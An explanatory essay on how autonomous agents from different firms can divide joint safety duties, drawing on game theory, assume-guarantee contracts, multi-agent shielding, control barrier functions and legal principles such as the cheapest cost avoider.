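# Who should yield when autonomous agents' safety obligations conflict

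## Actions that are safe alone and unsafe together

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions, such as a self-driving car, a ship without a crew, a delivery robot, or a program that books or buys things for a company. Most safety rules for such systems apply to one agent at a time. A car must keep below a certain speed, or a robot must stay out of a certain room, and an inspector can check either rule by watching that agent alone. Other rules, called joint safety requirements, apply to what several agents do together. For example, two trains may each use a stretch of single track, but not at the same time, and an inspector who watches only one train cannot tell whether they are complying. Meeting a joint safety requirement usually means that one agent yields, which means it holds back so that another can act safely. The agent that may proceed has priority.

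Drivers and ship captains have long faced the question of who should yield, which is settled by law. The same question arises when autonomous agents from different companies meet and no person on the spot is in charge. Engineers have treated it as a problem of verification, economists as one of bargaining, and lawyers as one of duty.

### Two robots at a passage

Two delivery robots, A and B, belong to different firms and arrive at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for one. Each must choose to go or wait before seeing the other's choice. Going alone is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, and waiting is worth 0. If both go, they collide and each loses 20.

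| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes** | 6, 0 | −20, −20 |

A's payoff comes first in each cell. Three of the four combinations are safe, and the joint requirement excludes only the fourth, the collision. The figures are invented, but most of what follows depends only on their order, with crossing alone best, waiting next and a crash worst.

### Deadlock

A safety engineer at A's firm who knows nothing about B's software might well program A to take an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. This rule requires no communication and no trust in another company's code, and the engineer can test it on A alone. Under the rule, A waits, because waiting is safe whatever B does, while going is unsafe if B goes too. If the engineer at B's firm writes the same rule, B also waits. Nothing changes while they wait, so neither robot can ever proceed,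 which is called a deadlock.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of the same pattern. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. The paper studies shields, which are filters that remove unsafe actions from an agent's options before it acts. If each agent's shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, both agents can choose only 0. This rules out (1,0), which is safe and, in the paper's example, the best outcome for the team. The proposed remedy is an obligation, a restriction on one agent that the other may rely on. If agent 2 must always choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

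Suppose B is obligated to wait at the passage whenever A is at the other end. A may then go, and the outcome is 6 for A and 0 for B. If A has the obligation instead, the outcome is 0 for A and 4 for B. An assignment of obligations to agents is called an allocation. Either of these allocations ends the deadlock without a collision, provided the obligated robot waits.

Both allocations are asymmetric, and they have to be. Each robot picks from its own permitted actions without seeing the other's pick, so if both have permission to go, both may go at once. If neither has permission, they are back in deadlock. The two firms can take turns from one meeting to the next, but at any single meeting one robot bears the duty and the other does not. (Engineers can certify such obligations together, as a contract, in settings a good deal messier than this one.)

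Something close to this has happened on a public road. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, describes a standoff that pedestrians filmed between three driverless taxis, a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab. He observes that developers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. A Chinese-language news item, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), reports that the cars met in Austin, Texas, on a narrow street with parked vehicles on both sides. According to the person who filmed them, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, and after repeated moves back and forth none of the cars had got through. The cars had no way to exchange messages or negotiate priority with one another.

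A bystander's video cannot show why each car moved as it did. The incident is also not a pure example of actions that are safe alone and unsafe together, since one car apparently tried to yield. If the description is right, trying to yield was not enough without some agreement on which car would back up and how far.

### What the payoffs alone would produce

Now suppose both firms drop the cautious rule and program their robots to get the highest payoff they can. The usual way to predict the result is to find a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A cell of the table is an equilibrium if neither robot would gain by switching on its own.

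If both wait, A could gain 6 by going, so mutual waiting is not an equilibrium. The deadlock therefore came from the safety rule, not from self-interest. If both go, either robot could gain 20 by waiting. If A goes and B waits, switching would take A from 6 to 0 or B from 0 to −20, so neither has a reason to do it. The same holds when B goes and A waits. The game's only pure equilibria, those in which neither robot chooses at random, are therefore the two asymmetric allocations.

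There is one more equilibrium, in which both robots randomise. Let A go with probability p. By going, B can then expect

4(1 − p) − 20p = 4 − 24p,

against 0 for waiting. B is willing to leave its choice to chance only if the two are equal, which gives p = 1/6. The same calculation for A, with q as the probability that B goes, gives 6 − 26q = 0 and q = 3/13. Both robots go in 1/6 × 3/13 = 1/26 of their meetings. In about 64% of meetings both wait, in 19% B crosses alone and in 13% A does. Each robot's expected payoff is 0, the same as in the deadlock, only now with a crash once in every 26 meetings on average.

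In this mixed equilibrium, B crosses more often than A, although A has more to gain, because each robot's probability of crossing depends on the other's payoffs. Harsher penalties do not raise either robot's expected payoff. If the penalty for a collision were 100 instead of 20, collisions would fall to about one in 459 meetings, but both robots would wait in 91% of meetings and their expected payoffs would still be 0.

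Neither robot can work out what to do from a list of the three equilibria. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, raised this objection to the equilibrium concept in general. A player has reason to play its part in an equilibrium only if it believes the other will play the matching part, and the other's reason depends on the same kind of belief about the first player. He wrote that to many this will sound circular, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". He found it most perplexing in games with several equilibria. At the passage, A may act on the equilibrium in which A goes while B acts on the one in which B goes, and they crash.

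Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Biologists call it Hawk-Dove and use it to model animals competing for a resource worth less than the injuries from a fight. In the textbook version, a player who yields does better if the other yields too, but a robot that waits at the passage gets 0 either way. This difference affects what a signal can achieve.

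### A shared signal

A traffic light at the passage could show green to one robot and red to the other, chosen by a fair coin before each meeting. If both obey, they never collide, and the expected payoff per meeting is 3 for A and 2 for B. Obeying is also in each robot's own interest. A robot that sees red can infer that the other has green and is about to go, so it would lose 20 by going too. If it sees green instead, it can infer that the other will wait, so it gains by going.

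In *Correlated Equilibria*, a University of Pennsylvania lecture, Roth (2025) analyzes the same game with payoffs of 1 for going alone and −100 for a crash. Without a light, each driver in the mixed equilibrium goes with probability 1/101, and both wait about 98% of the time. The light helps because it ties the two drivers' choices together, which no pair of independent random choices can do. If each driver tossed a private coin and went half the time, both would go in a quarter of their meetings.

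The idea goes back to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). The result is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that each player, knowing only its own recommended action, does best to follow it if the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria achieve outcomes that no Nash equilibrium can. Aumann illustrated this with a game of Chicken in which two players who both yield get 6 each, a player who yields alone gets 2 while the other gets 7, and a crash gives both 0. A mediator picks one of the three crash-free combinations, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only its own action. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to go, so obeying gives an expected (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying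 gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players obey and can expect 5 each, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium.

That kind of secrecy would not help A and B at the passage. Its purpose is to allow the outcome in which both yield, which is worth 0 to them. A light that both can see is therefore as good as anything a mediator could offer.

The light need not be fair, though. If it shows green to A in a fraction r of meetings, A's expected payoff is 6r and B's is 4(1 − r), and both have reason to obey whatever r is, including 0 and 1. So correlated equilibrium explains how agents can follow a signal without an enforcer, but not which signal they should follow. Someone has to choose r, or replace the light with a convention such as "first to arrive goes first".

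Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, review laboratory experiments on whether people actually follow a device's recommendations. In one with a Chicken game, by Duffy and Feltovich, people distinguished good advice from bad, following about 75% of recommendations from a device that was a correlated equilibrium and 53% from devices that were not. But 75% compliance would not be enough at the passage. If B ran the red light a quarter of the time, A's expected payoff from going on green would be 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 20 = −0.5, and A would do better to stay put. A breaks even when B runs the red light 3/13 of the time, about 23%, the same figure as in the mixed equilibrium. A program can obey a light far more reliably than a person does, but A's firm needs some reason to believe that B's program will.

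Aumann proved that if all players maximise their expected payoffs given their information, and their beliefs start from the same prior probabilities, their behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator such as a traffic light. Shared priors are a strong assumption for two firms that trained their robots on different data. If robot A is 90% sure that robot B will wait, and B is 90% sure that A will, going looks profitable to both, and they can collide every time they meet.

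### The same problem without vehicles

Suppose two firms share a power line that carries 10 megawatts. One firm's software agent decides when to charge a fleet of vans, and the other's decides when to run an electric furnace. Each job draws 6 megawatts, so the line can carry either one, but running both overloads it and cuts off both firms. If each agent started only when the line could not overload, whatever the other did, the vans would never charge and the furnace would never run. A timetable would solve this. The two agents need it more than the robots do, because neither can tell when the other is about to start.

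### Two senses of conflict

The passage and the power line are conflicts between agents. Two agents face one joint requirement, and resolving the conflict means deciding which of them yields. People also speak of conflict when a single agent owes incompatible duties to several others. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) has an example of each. In the first, two autonomous vehicles approach a narrowing road, each claiming the right of way. In the second, a dog runs into a car's path, and the car must hit the dog, hit the roadside barrier or swerve towards oncoming traffic. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a more ordinary clash of duties. A driver should not cross a double yellow line and should not obstruct traffic, but a driver behind a stopped delivery truck cannot obey both rules. Waymo's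 cars now cross the line, as a human driver would.

An agent resolves a clash of duties by ranking them, and it may not matter whether any other agent gives way. The two kinds of conflict can still overlap. If backing out to let A through would block a fire exit that B's firm has promised the landlord to keep clear, B cannot satisfy both A's firm and the landlord.

AIhub defines an agent as being in conflict when it believes that reaching its goals may depend on another agent compromising theirs. By this definition, a mistaken belief is enough to put an agent in conflict. For example, agent A may wait for agent B when B has already parked at the far end for the night.

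### Agents with different principals

A principal is the person or organisation for which an agent acts. If one firm owned both robots, it should send A, because A's crossing is worth 6 and B's is worth 4. Adalat and colleagues assume this kind of common interest. Their agents share a team reward, and a learning algorithm searches for the set of obligations that brings the highest total.

A and B are not on the same team. Under the allocation with the highest total, B's firm gets nothing at any meeting and has no claim on the 6 that A's firm collects. B still has a reason to comply, since a crash is worse than waiting. But B's firm would prefer the other allocation, which is equally safe and also an equilibrium, so A's firm can't object to it on grounds of safety or stability. The firms could bargain over how often each robot goes, and each would want the split that favours its own robot.

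The appeal to the highest total also has a weakness, because adding up payoffs across firms requires a common unit. Suppose B's firm counts in units half the size, so that a crossing is worth 8 to B and a collision −40. B's behaviour does not change, and A's probability in the mixed equilibrium is still 1/6, but the total now favours B. Money could serve as the common unit, but B's firm may be the only party that knows what a crossing is worth to it, and a rule that gives priority to the higher figure gives the firm an incentive to report a high one.

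## Working out which divisions of the duty are safe

Before the two firms argue over which robot should wait, they need to know which divisions of the duty would prevent a crash. At the passage, they can count them. A division gives each robot a set of permitted actions, which may be going, waiting or both, so there are nine divisions. Four let both robots go, so a crash is possible. One requires both to wait, which is safe but brings back the deadlock. In the other four, one robot must wait and the other is allowed to go, and only these are worth bargaining over.

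Most systems have too many states to count by hand, and one agent's promise often makes sense only if another agent keeps its own. The first step is still to list the allocations that guarantee safety, and the second is to choose among them. Firms that bargain first may agree on a division that their robots cannot carry out.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Engineers write such a division as a set of assume-guarantee contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about everything outside a component with a guarantee about the component. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) gives the current definition, under which a component meets its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. If the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the component. Engineers have used these contracts for about twenty years, and some now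 write them for language-model agents.

At the passage, B's contract could assume nothing and guarantee that B waits whenever A is at the other end. A's contract could assume that B does this and guarantee that A crosses without hitting B. When the firms combine the two contracts, B's guarantee satisfies A's assumption, so the combined contract assumes nothing about the outside world.

Suppose each firm promises that its robot will stay out of the passage as long as the other robot stays out. Both robots enter at the same moment and crash. Neither firm has broken its promise, because each promise lapsed when the other robot entered. The promises looked reassuring only because each firm was counting on the other's, and neither firm had promised to keep its robot out unconditionally.

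### Putting the promises in order

One remedy is to forbid circles. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, arrange the agents in a line. The first agent's guarantee rests on no assumption, each later agent may assume the guarantee of the one before it, and the last agent's guarantee is the joint requirement φ itself:

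⟨nothing⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩, …, ⟨Gₙ₋₁⟩ Cₙ ⟨φ⟩

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the agents, with the assumption on the left of each and the guarantee on the right.

Their example is a line of cars on a road. Every second each car brakes, coasts or accelerates, and every gap must stay above zero and below 200 metres. The obvious division, which makes each car responsible for the gap in front of it, fails for every car except the rearmost, even though it puts exactly one car in charge of each gap. A car cannot stop the one behind from running into it. In the model, a crash brings both cars to a standstill, and a stopped car can no longer control the gap ahead.

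The solution is to let each car assume, much as human drivers do, that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car has nothing behind it and doesn't need this assumption, so an engineer can compute its shield first. That shield guarantees that the rearmost car never hits the car ahead, which justifies the assumption the car ahead needs for its own shield, and so on up the line.

The time needed to compute a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables it tracks. Each car here tracks only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, and Brorholt and colleagues cut the computing time from hours to seconds across their two case studies. The finished shields need no messages between cars. Someone still has to propose the guarantees, because the method takes them as given.

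In some tasks, each agent's promise depends on the other's, so neither can be proved first. Suppose two robots from different firms are carrying a sheet of glass, one at each end. Each can hold its end steady only while the other does, because a tilting sheet slides out of both grippers.

### Certifying all the promises at once

Adalat and colleagues allow promises that rely on one another and check the whole set together. A contract gives each agent one local obligation, and each agent may assume that all the others keep theirs. An obligation is a formula built from temporal operators such as "always", "at the next step" and a weak "until". One example is "B waits until A has left the passage". Because this "until" is weak, B satisfies the obligation by waiting forever if A never leaves.

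A candidate contract must pass two tests to be certified. First, the joint requirement must hold whenever every agent keeps its obligations. Second, from the starting position, the agents must be able to keep those obligations for as long as the system runs, each choosing from its own permitted actions without seeing what the others choose. If both robots promise only to enter the passage slowly, the contract fails the first test, since slow robots can still collide. A promise by B that A will stay out passes the first test but fails the second, because B has no means of keeping A out.

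To test whether the agents can keep their promises, an algorithm starts with every possible state of the world, together with a record of how each obligation stands. It deletes the states in which someone has already broken an obligation. Then it deletes every state from which the agents cannot guarantee that they will stay within the remaining states. Each deletion may remove that guarantee from other states, so the algorithm repeats this step until a pass deletes nothing. The contract passes if the starting state is in the final set, which is called a fixed point.

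Suppose B needs one step to stop. If A is inside the passage and B is one step from the entrance at full speed, nothing has gone wrong yet, but B can't avoid entering. The algorithm deletes that state. It may also have to delete the state before it, if B was already going too fast to slow down in time. In the remaining states, B starts braking early enough.

The algorithm keeps a state only if it can give each agent a non-empty set of permitted actions such that every combination of one action from each set leads to another state it keeps. Adalat and colleagues call these sets together a rectangle. Each agent's set becomes its mask, the list of actions its shield allows.

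In their two-agent example, where only (1,1) is unsafe, the contract "agent 2 always chooses 0" gives agent 1 the mask {0, 1} and agent 2 the mask {0}. The possible outcomes are then (0,0) and (1,0). The contract also rules out the safe outcome (0,1), for the same reason that the two robots at the passage cannot both have permission to go.

The robots' promises can safely depend on each other here because the proof moves forward one time step at a time. The glass starts level. If it is level at one step, and every permitted movement of one robot keeps it level whatever permitted movement the other makes, it is level at the next step.

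When a state has more than one rectangle available, the software picks the one that permits the most actions in total, breaking ties by a fixed ordering of the actions. At the passage, "A may go or wait, B must wait" permits three actions, and so does its mirror image. If the contract did not already specify which robot waits, the ordering would decide. This makes the shield reproducible, but B's firm would be unlikely to accept the ordering as a reason for B to wait.

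Each agent must also be able to work out its mask from what it can observe. Giving B a duty to wait whenever A is at the other end is no use if B cannot tell whether A is there.

### Holding the door

A simulated task called Pressure Plate shows how much a promise can make possible. A runner has to pass two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while a helper, called a holder, stands on a plate. Until someone reaches the goal, the agents must together ensure that a runner in or beyond a doorway always has a way back.

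Without promises, a holder might step off its plate at any moment and trap the runner, so no independent set of shields can meet the requirement and also let the runner through. Adalat and colleagues gave the runner a cruder rule that kept it out of the doorways and everything beyond them. In the certified contract, the holders promise not to leave their plates until someone reaches the goal, and the runner promises to keep a way back, so the runner may go through. The runner relies on the holders but they do not rely on it, so this contract does not need the circular method.

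Pressure Plate was one of six simulated tasks on which they compared 15 variants of learning algorithms, some without shields, some with ordinary shields and some with contracts.

| Task | Joint requirement | Candidate contracts | Certified | Do independent shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Every gap stays within bounds | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Connector | Nobody blocks a reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | No |
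| Flatland (trains) | No train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent fails in an attempt to pick up food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Pressure Plate | The runner keeps a way back | 2 | 1 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Empty robots clear the way for robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | No |

In the Connector task, two agents lay routes across a small grid. One has reserved the centre cell but cannot force the other off it, and the other has no duty to avoid that cell until a contract creates one. In the warehouse, whether an empty robot's move clears the way can depend on what the loaded robot does in the same step. In some states, no move by the empty robot is safe against everything the loaded robot might do, so an independent shield would block every move.

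Where ordinary shields were possible, the contracts earned more reward than the shields and came close to a system in which one central controller moved every agent. Each result rests on three training runs. But the number of certified contracts probably overstates how much choice there is, because Adalat and colleagues list at most two retained contracts per task with obligations stricter than the joint requirement, and none for the warehouse.

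### Choosing from the certified list

To find the certified contract with the highest team reward, the agents try one for five or ten episodes and average the reward over the whole team. They then choose contracts that have scored well recently more often, and usually give some extra trials to those they have seldom used.

This works for a team. In Pressure Plate, the holders stand still so that the runner can reach the goal, and the designers reward them for getting to their plates, so they lose little by doing this duty. A firm whose robot held a door for a competitor's runner would want to know what it got in return, and an average over both firms' robots would not show that.

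The safety proof doesn't depend on the reward, though. Adalat and colleagues prove that agents may switch between certified contracts from one episode to the next, in any sequence, and remain safe. The firms at the passage could therefore keep the list of certified contracts but choose among them by taking turns or bargaining instead. They would still need a single model of both robots accurate enough for the proof, so each firm would have to disclose a good deal about how its robot moves or trust a third party with that information.

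### A behavioural contract for cars

A car meets too many other cars to certify a separate contract with each. An alternative is a protocol that every car follows on the assumption that the others do too. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) works out such a protocol for cars that move in steps on a grid. It builds on earlier work by Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray on what they called assume-guarantee profiles.

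Every car must always have a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. No car may do anything that would make its own or another car's backup plan unsafe. Within that limit, cars further ahead on the same stretch of road act before those behind, and each selects its preferred action using ten ranked rules.

If a car's planned lane change would conflict with the move of a car beside or behind it, it sends that car a request. The car that has gone longest without making progress wins, and identity numbers break ties. If the car that received the request loses, it has to brake. A car is not allowed to send a request if the other car could not make enough room even by braking as hard as possible.

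Cai and colleagues prove that if every car starts with a safe backup plan and follows the protocol, no two cars ever collide. The proof again goes step by step, showing that if every car has a safe backup plan at one step, the protocol allows only actions that leave every car with one at the next.

The proof assumes that all cars have the same dynamics, that they read one another's intentions and waiting counts without error, and that there are no pedestrians or cyclists. It also assumes that traffic lights control every intersection and that no road has more than two lanes in the same direction. A car that misreported how long it had waited would win conflicts it should lose, and the protocol has no way to detect the false report.

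Progress is harder to prove than safety, because cars can fill a loop of road so that each waits for the one in front and none can move. Cai and colleagues guarantee that every car reaches its destination only in sparse traffic, when the whole network has fewer than M − 1 cars, where M is the number of grid points in the smallest loop, excluding intersections. If the smallest loop has 40 such points, the guarantee covers at most 38 cars across the network.

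The bound is cautious. No deadlock occurred in simulations with more cars than it allows, and no cars collided in 100 runs on each of three maps. Within 250 steps, an average of 77% of the cars reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a small city grid and 43% on a large one. New cars kept entering, so some had only just set off when a run ended.

### Splitting a duty between moving vehicles

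One robot bears the whole duty at the passage, but two vehicles approaching each other on a road can share the duty because both can slow down a little. The safe divisions then form a range of numbers instead of a list, and finding that range requires a tool from control theory.

Let h(x) measure how far a state x is from danger. It might be the gap between two vehicles minus the smallest gap allowed, so that the safe states are those in which h(x) ≥ 0. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available action satisfies

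dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The condition allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α(h) = 0.5h and a spare gap of 10 metres, the vehicles may close at up to 5 metres per second. With 1 metre to spare they may close at only half a metre per second. Vehicles that start safe and always satisfy the condition never leave the safe set.

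The rate dh/dt depends on what both vehicles do, so this is a joint requirement. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, show how to divide it for robots that control their velocities directly. If the robots are at x_A and x_B with velocities u_A and u_B, and must stay a distance R apart, then h = |x_A − x_B|² − R². With α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

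−2(x_A − x_B)·u_A + 2(x_A − x_B)·u_B ≤ kh.

The first term depends only on A's velocity and the second only on B's. So each robot can take responsibility for its own term:

−2(x_A − x_B)·u_A ≤ w_A kh and 2(x_A − x_B)·u_B ≤ w_B kh, with w_A + w_B = 1.

Adding these two inequalities gives the joint one. Each robot can check its own inequality without knowing how fast the other is about to move.

Suppose the robots approach head-on along a corridor, 10 metres apart, with R = 2 metres and k = 0.5. Then h = 96, and the joint condition allows them to close at up to 2.4 metres per second. With equal weights, each robot may approach at up to 1.2 metres per second. Lyu and colleagues instead calculate the weights from personality scores, which are higher for more altruistic robots. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, their formula gives A a weight of 0.15 and B a weight of 0.85. A may then approach at up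 to about 0.35 metres per second and B at up to about 2.05. The more altruistic robot gets the smaller weight because the weight is its share of the permitted closing speed.

These robots can stop instantly, and a stationary robot satisfies its inequality whatever its weight. Vehicles with momentum can't stop instantly. Suppose A is a loaded lorry and B a car, meeting on a narrow road, and the barrier condition requires their braking to add up to at least 6 m/s². A can supply 2 and B can supply 8. Equal shares would require 3 from each, which A cannot deliver, although together they can supply 10. Shares proportional to ability require 6 × 2/10 = 1.2 from A and 6 × 8/10 = 4.8 from B, and both can comply.

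Other divisions work too. A's share can be anything from nothing, with B doing all the braking, to a third, with A supplying 2 m/s² and B supplying 4. If the pair needed 9 m/s², A's share would have to be between one ninth and two ninths. If they needed 10, it would have to be exactly one fifth, which is the proportional share. The proportional share works whenever any division does, but that doesn't establish whether it is fair to ask more of B because of its greater ability.

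*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from equal shares and adds a correction for each agent. The corrections must not sum to less than zero. For the lorry and the car, corrections of −1.8 and +1.8 turn equal shares of 3 into 1.2 and 4.8. Adding a correction also works for vehicles already moving towards danger, a case the robots' weights were not designed to handle.

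The duty can also be divided by limiting what each vehicle may do. In *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) consider a car joining a motorway lane in which another is already travelling fast. They assume that the car in the lane will steer and accelerate only within reduced limits. They cap the joining car's speed but let it use its full steering and braking, because it has to yield. They compute the positions from which a collision could become unavoidable. With equal limits, they get a noticeably different set of positions, so the same merge can count as safe under one division and unsafe under another. They observe that all but the most cautious manoeuvres are safe only if the other drivers behave responsibly.

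### Learning the split from human drivers

The mathematics does not determine the weights, and several groups have tried to estimate them from recordings of people driving. Cosner and colleagues used data from Boston's Seaport district in nuScenes, a public collection of driving records. They trained a neural network to predict each car's correction from a map and the two cars' relative motion, so that the drivers' recorded actions would satisfy the barrier condition.

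Recordings of driving are ambiguous because they don't show whether a driver slowed down for the other car or wanted to go slower anyway. Cosner and colleagues favoured the largest responsibilities that were still consistent with what the drivers did. Their network learned that a car behind bears more responsibility than the car in front, and that a car waiting at an intersection bears more than one already crossing.

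They then used the learned split in a safety filter, a program that alters a car's intended action only when necessary, and ran it in 120 simulated ten-second scenes. They compared it with a filter that used an even split and one designed for the worst possible behavior from every other car.

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that violates the filter's condition | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
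| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered (their metric) | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The worst-case filter would have flagged 44% of ordinary human driving as unsafe, which is a good measure of how cautious a car becomes when it relies on no one else. The learned split was as safe as the filter and covered more distance. But its advantage over an even split was only two scenes out of 120, with one scene (0.83%) against three (2.5%).

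Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as willingness to depart from what one wanted to do. In their model the agents jointly minimise

γ_A × (A's departure)² + γ_B × (B's departure)²

while respecting the barrier condition as far as they can, and the weights γ sum to one. A larger weight means less responsibility, the reverse of the convention for corrections. If neither the lorry nor the car wanted to brake, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would again produce 1.2 and 4.8.

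The data came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. From recordings in which a faster car came from behind and overtook, the model learned that the slower car yields. In other recordings, the cars started side by side at equal speed, and sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other. When trained on these, the model averaged the two opposite patterns and predicted equal responsibility in every situation, which matched neither pattern.

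In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) predict a range of possible allocations of responsibility, with a probability for each. They used five minutes of drone footage of one intersection, which gave about 30,000 data points. Nobody can observe responsibility directly, so they tested how well the model predicted where cars would be over the next second. Its average error was between 0.18 and 0.22 metres, depending on the version, compared with 0.41 metres for a baseline in which every driver ignored the others. A network that predicted the drivers' actions directly, without modelling responsibility, had an even lower error of 0.14 metres.

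The two versions with the smallest average errors learned to assign every driver the same responsibility in every situation. So a model can predict well without showing who yields. The versions that assigned drivers different responsibilities had slightly larger average errors but fewer large ones, and in the case that Remy and colleagues examined closely, their preferred version matched intuition about which car should wait.

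Even a perfect model of this kind would describe only who does yield, not who should. Drivers may yield to a car coming up fast from behind because they are afraid of it. If a company taught its cars to copy this habit, they would reward speeding. The results also depend on what the researchers assume each driver wanted. The 2026 model assumes that everyone at the intersection would like to travel at 10 metres per second, so a driver who prefers 6 may appear to be yielding.

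Learned allocations are useful for predicting what human drivers will accept and expect. They do not by themselves prove that a division is safe, and both of Remy's models allow slight violations of the barrier condition when the agents cannot satisfy it. An engineer who takes weights from data still has to check that every vehicle can fulfill its share of the duty.

### How a division fails

A check often fails because obligations that look sensible on paper leave an agent with no permitted action in some state, like the warehouse robot or the lorry that must supply 3 m/s² of braking and has only 2. Two laws that impose contradictory duties would have the same effect. Such states may be rare. Equal shares between the lorry and the car work until the pair needs more than 4 m/s², so a test on a dry day with light traffic could easily miss the problem.

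Other divisions rest on an assumption that nobody guarantees. A's firm might assume that B stops two metres from the passage, while B's firm has promised only one. Each firm's tests pass, and someone finds the mismatch when they compare the two contracts line by line.

Narter and colleagues describe a subtler case, in an emergency-braking system adapted from earlier work. The system treats an obstacle as urgent within 10 metres and as a warning between 10 and 15. The earlier version assumed that the urgent and warning conditions would each always end eventually. An obstacle that moved back and forth across the 10-metre line forever would satisfy both assumptions, but the car would never move. Narter and colleagues instead assume that the road will always become completely clear eventually. This repairs the proof, but nothing guarantees that other traffic will behave that way.

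The most common failure is a division under which nothing ever happens. Cai and colleagues note that cars that all stop permanently are perfectly safe. Adalat and colleagues' obligations can express only that something must never happen or that one condition must hold until another does, so they cannot express "A will eventually cross". They avoided the problem for their trains by classifying deadlock as an unsafe state.

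B's duty to wait whenever A is at the other end of the passage is safe, but if A parks there, B waits all night. The firms can add a deadline that requires A to cross or move away within a minute of arriving. The same methods can certify this deadline, and a recording can show that A missed it, whereas no finite recording can show that A broke a promise to cross or move away "eventually". A can meet the deadline by crossing only if B waits, and B gets its turn only if A meets the deadline.

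## Principles for choosing who gives way

Every safe division that lets a robot through the passage requires one robot to wait, so the firms need a reason for choosing which one. They could pick the robot that loses less by waiting, the one with better brakes, or the one that arrived second. These reasons all sound sensible, but they often lead to different choices.

Suppose B reaches the passage three seconds before A. A has better brakes, and it waited the last time they met. A is carrying lunches, while B is carrying medicine that a patient needs soon, but B's firm earns its usual 4 for the trip. A is heading east, and a sign gives priority to eastbound robots. A crash would still cost each firm 20.

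Whatever principle the firms adopt has to work in a few seconds, between machines with little reason to trust each other. Five questions help to compare the candidates:

- Can both robots determine the answer from what they observe?
- Does the principle always pick exactly one robot?
- Can a robot fake the facts that decide it?
- What does it cost in total?
- Who bears the burden over time?

### The lowest cost of yielding

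Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that when two activities interfere with each other, we shouldn't start by asking which one causes the harm. For robots, that would mean not starting with which one is causing the danger. Economists of the time would usually have made a smoky factory compensate its neighbours, taxed it or moved it away from them. But stopping the smoke harms the factory, just as the smoke harms the neighbours, so Coase wrote, "We are dealing with a problem of a reciprocal nature". Someone has to decide which of them may harm the other. In a fuller version of the passage, which the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) reprints, Coase adds that "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm".

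At the passage, making A wait costs 6 and making B wait costs 4, so B should wait.

Sometimes the party that suffers the damage is the one that should change its behaviour. In one of Coase's examples, a farmer spends $10 growing a crop worth $12, and a neighbour's cattle trample $3 worth of it. If the farmer left the land unplanted, he would give up a $2 profit, which is less than the $3 of damage this would prevent.

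Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the law's choice of who bears the damage would not affect what people do. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, keeping it costs him the $3 the farmer would have paid him to give it up. The herd is the same size either way, and the law affects only which of the two is richer.

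To agree on a different rule, people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Two robots a few seconds from a collision have no time for this, so they have to follow the rule they started with. For such cases, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest putting the cost of accidents on the party that can avoid them most cheaply, which lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider.

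The comparison between the parties is essential. Calabresi and Hirschoff contrast their approach with the test of the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected losses without it. If A and B crash, both are at fault under Hand's test, since waiting would have cost A only 6 and B only 4. If two robots each applied the test in advance and expected the other to go, both would wait.

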